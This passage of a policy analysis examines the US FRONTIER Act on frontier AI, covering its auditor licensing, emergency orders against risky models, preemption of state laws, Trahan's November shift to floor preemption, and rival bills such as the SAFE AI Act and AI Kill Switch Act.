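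The developer still chooses the organisation. Licensing should reduce the pressure to please the client, because applicants must show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding. An organisation can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless the developer ignored its warning about the problem. The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on how independent these organisations are.

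However, the bill protects licensed organisations from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim can prove that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few organisations would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them, but the protection removes a reason to be careful and leaves the Under Secretary mostly responsible for disciplining them.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before that order, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding.

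If the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 June, the developer would have until 11 June to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide. The provisional order would lapse by 16 July. A final order issued on 15 July would last until 13 October.

Disobeying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would also apply to fine-tuned versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs.

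The definition of "imminent catastrophic risk" is broader than the word "imminent" suggests. It covers a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable possibility of harm. A Secretary could argue that the possibility is present today even if the harm is years away. A developer would reply that "imminent" must mean the harm itself is close. Except for constitutional claims, courts could review that dispute only after a final order.

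The procedure would also benefit developers, because it would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

### What the original bill would do to state laws

Section 9 bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: outside auditing, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the section's targets. California might argue that obligations it imposed in 2025 are not "new". That argument looks weak, because the section forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such rules.

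States would keep their general laws, their rules on how businesses use AI and their protections for children. The bill would therefore preempt less state law than the June draft. Saxena reports that Trahan's office had named California's AB 2013, on training data, among the laws the June draft would displace, while the FRONTIER Act would probably leave AB 2013 in force because that law is not about catastrophic risk. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes outside auditing of AI companies, welcomed the narrower preemption in a statement that Capitol Releases reposted.

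Even so, Section 9 would block more state requirements than the federal duties would replace. It would protect developers of any AI model, although the federal duties start at 10^26 operations. A state could not require a catastrophic risk report from the developer of a smaller model that proved unusually good at cyberattacks. Section 9 would also stop states from requiring reports of safeguard failures, although a safeguard failure alone does not meet the federal definition of an incident.

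Section 9 has no delayed start date, but companies would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. California could therefore lose the power to enforce its framework rules a year before the federal ones began. Section 9's freeze also has no expiry date, whereas the June draft's would have ended after three years.

### Who wants which kind of preemption

Obernolte wants a single national rule, and his co-sponsor Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the bill for avoiding a "fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). Obernolte and Trahan had argued earlier, in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that people's protection should not depend on their zip code, because companies build advanced systems in one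 state and sell them in all 50.

The trade group CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging three frontier laws that share most of their wording and apply to a handful of companies.

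At a debate on 1 December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave a more concrete example of conflict. Some states require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information that websites could use to do it. The FRONTIER Act would not solve this problem for companies, because Section 9 leaves age verification to the states.

Anthropic also favours some preemption. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the company has privately given members of Congress a draft that would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

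Supporters of a federal floor would let states keep stricter rules. At the same debate, Butler said Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them, leaving courts to resolve direct conflicts. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, a California Democrat who joins the House leadership in January, accepts that federal rules can displace state ones but would reject a bill that treats the federal rules as a ceiling. He is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

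Fiefia comes closest to opposing preemption altogether. He calls the states "laboratories of democracy" and says they acted because Congress did not. But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines, the subject of the FRONTIER Act, to the federal government. His stronger objection is to freezing state law while the technology changes. He told the audience that three years was "a lifetime in AI", and that objection applies even more to a bill with no expiry date.

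A federal ceiling would spare developers some duplicate filings under the three existing frontier laws, but little else. The better argument for a ceiling is that it would limit laws states have not yet passed, such as New York's RAISE Act 2.0. A federal floor would allow more of those laws, but it would also let a state respond to a new danger while Congress was still debating it.

### The change of 19 November

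On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a new summary of the FRONTIER Act that replaces the ceiling with "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

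The new text will need a method for deciding which law is more protective. California's incident rules have a longer deadline and a narrower definition than the original federal bill, so they would presumably be preempted. Its ban on misleading statements is broader and would presumably remain in force. Comparing the laws clause by clause would therefore keep parts of SB 53, while comparing them as a whole could keep or remove all of it. If the text doesn't specify a method, a court will probably choose one in the first lawsuit.

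### Rival bills

On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it would let Utah and other states set their own safeguards, which conflicts with the White House's letter about HB 286.

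Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran had already introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July. The bill would require companies to be able to shut down their most expensive systems and to report incidents within 15 days. It would also allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a shutdown. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. It would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

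Anthropic's draft limits emergency powers more than the FRONTIER Act does. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and could do so only for listed dangers. But the draft would probably cover more companies. Under Anthropic's June framework, on which the draft is based, a developer of very large models qualifies if it either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, so a laboratory with a large enough research budget would be covered even if it had no sales.

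### Prospects in the new Congress

In the November elections, Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. An exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found that AI and data centres were a major factor for 56% of voters. The firm expects Democrats to press for frontier safety rules but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain while Trump remains president.

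A federal floor now has the better chance in the House. In the Senate, Democrats would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes usually required to end debate. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

Trump has reason to resist a floor because it would leave in place the strictest state laws, which he sought to remove with his December 2025 order. A floor would also give developers less in exchange for accepting federal duties. Republicans and the industry would more readily accept a ceiling, but Lieu and Trahan now oppose one. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. If he is right, Congress could pass those duties more easily than the clause about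 state law.

Obernolte hoped in September for a committee hearing on the bill in November and a floor vote in December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee that month, and its sponsors have since divided over preemption. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will have to be reintroduced. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so large developers will have to register with at least one state before the new Congress can vote on a bill.
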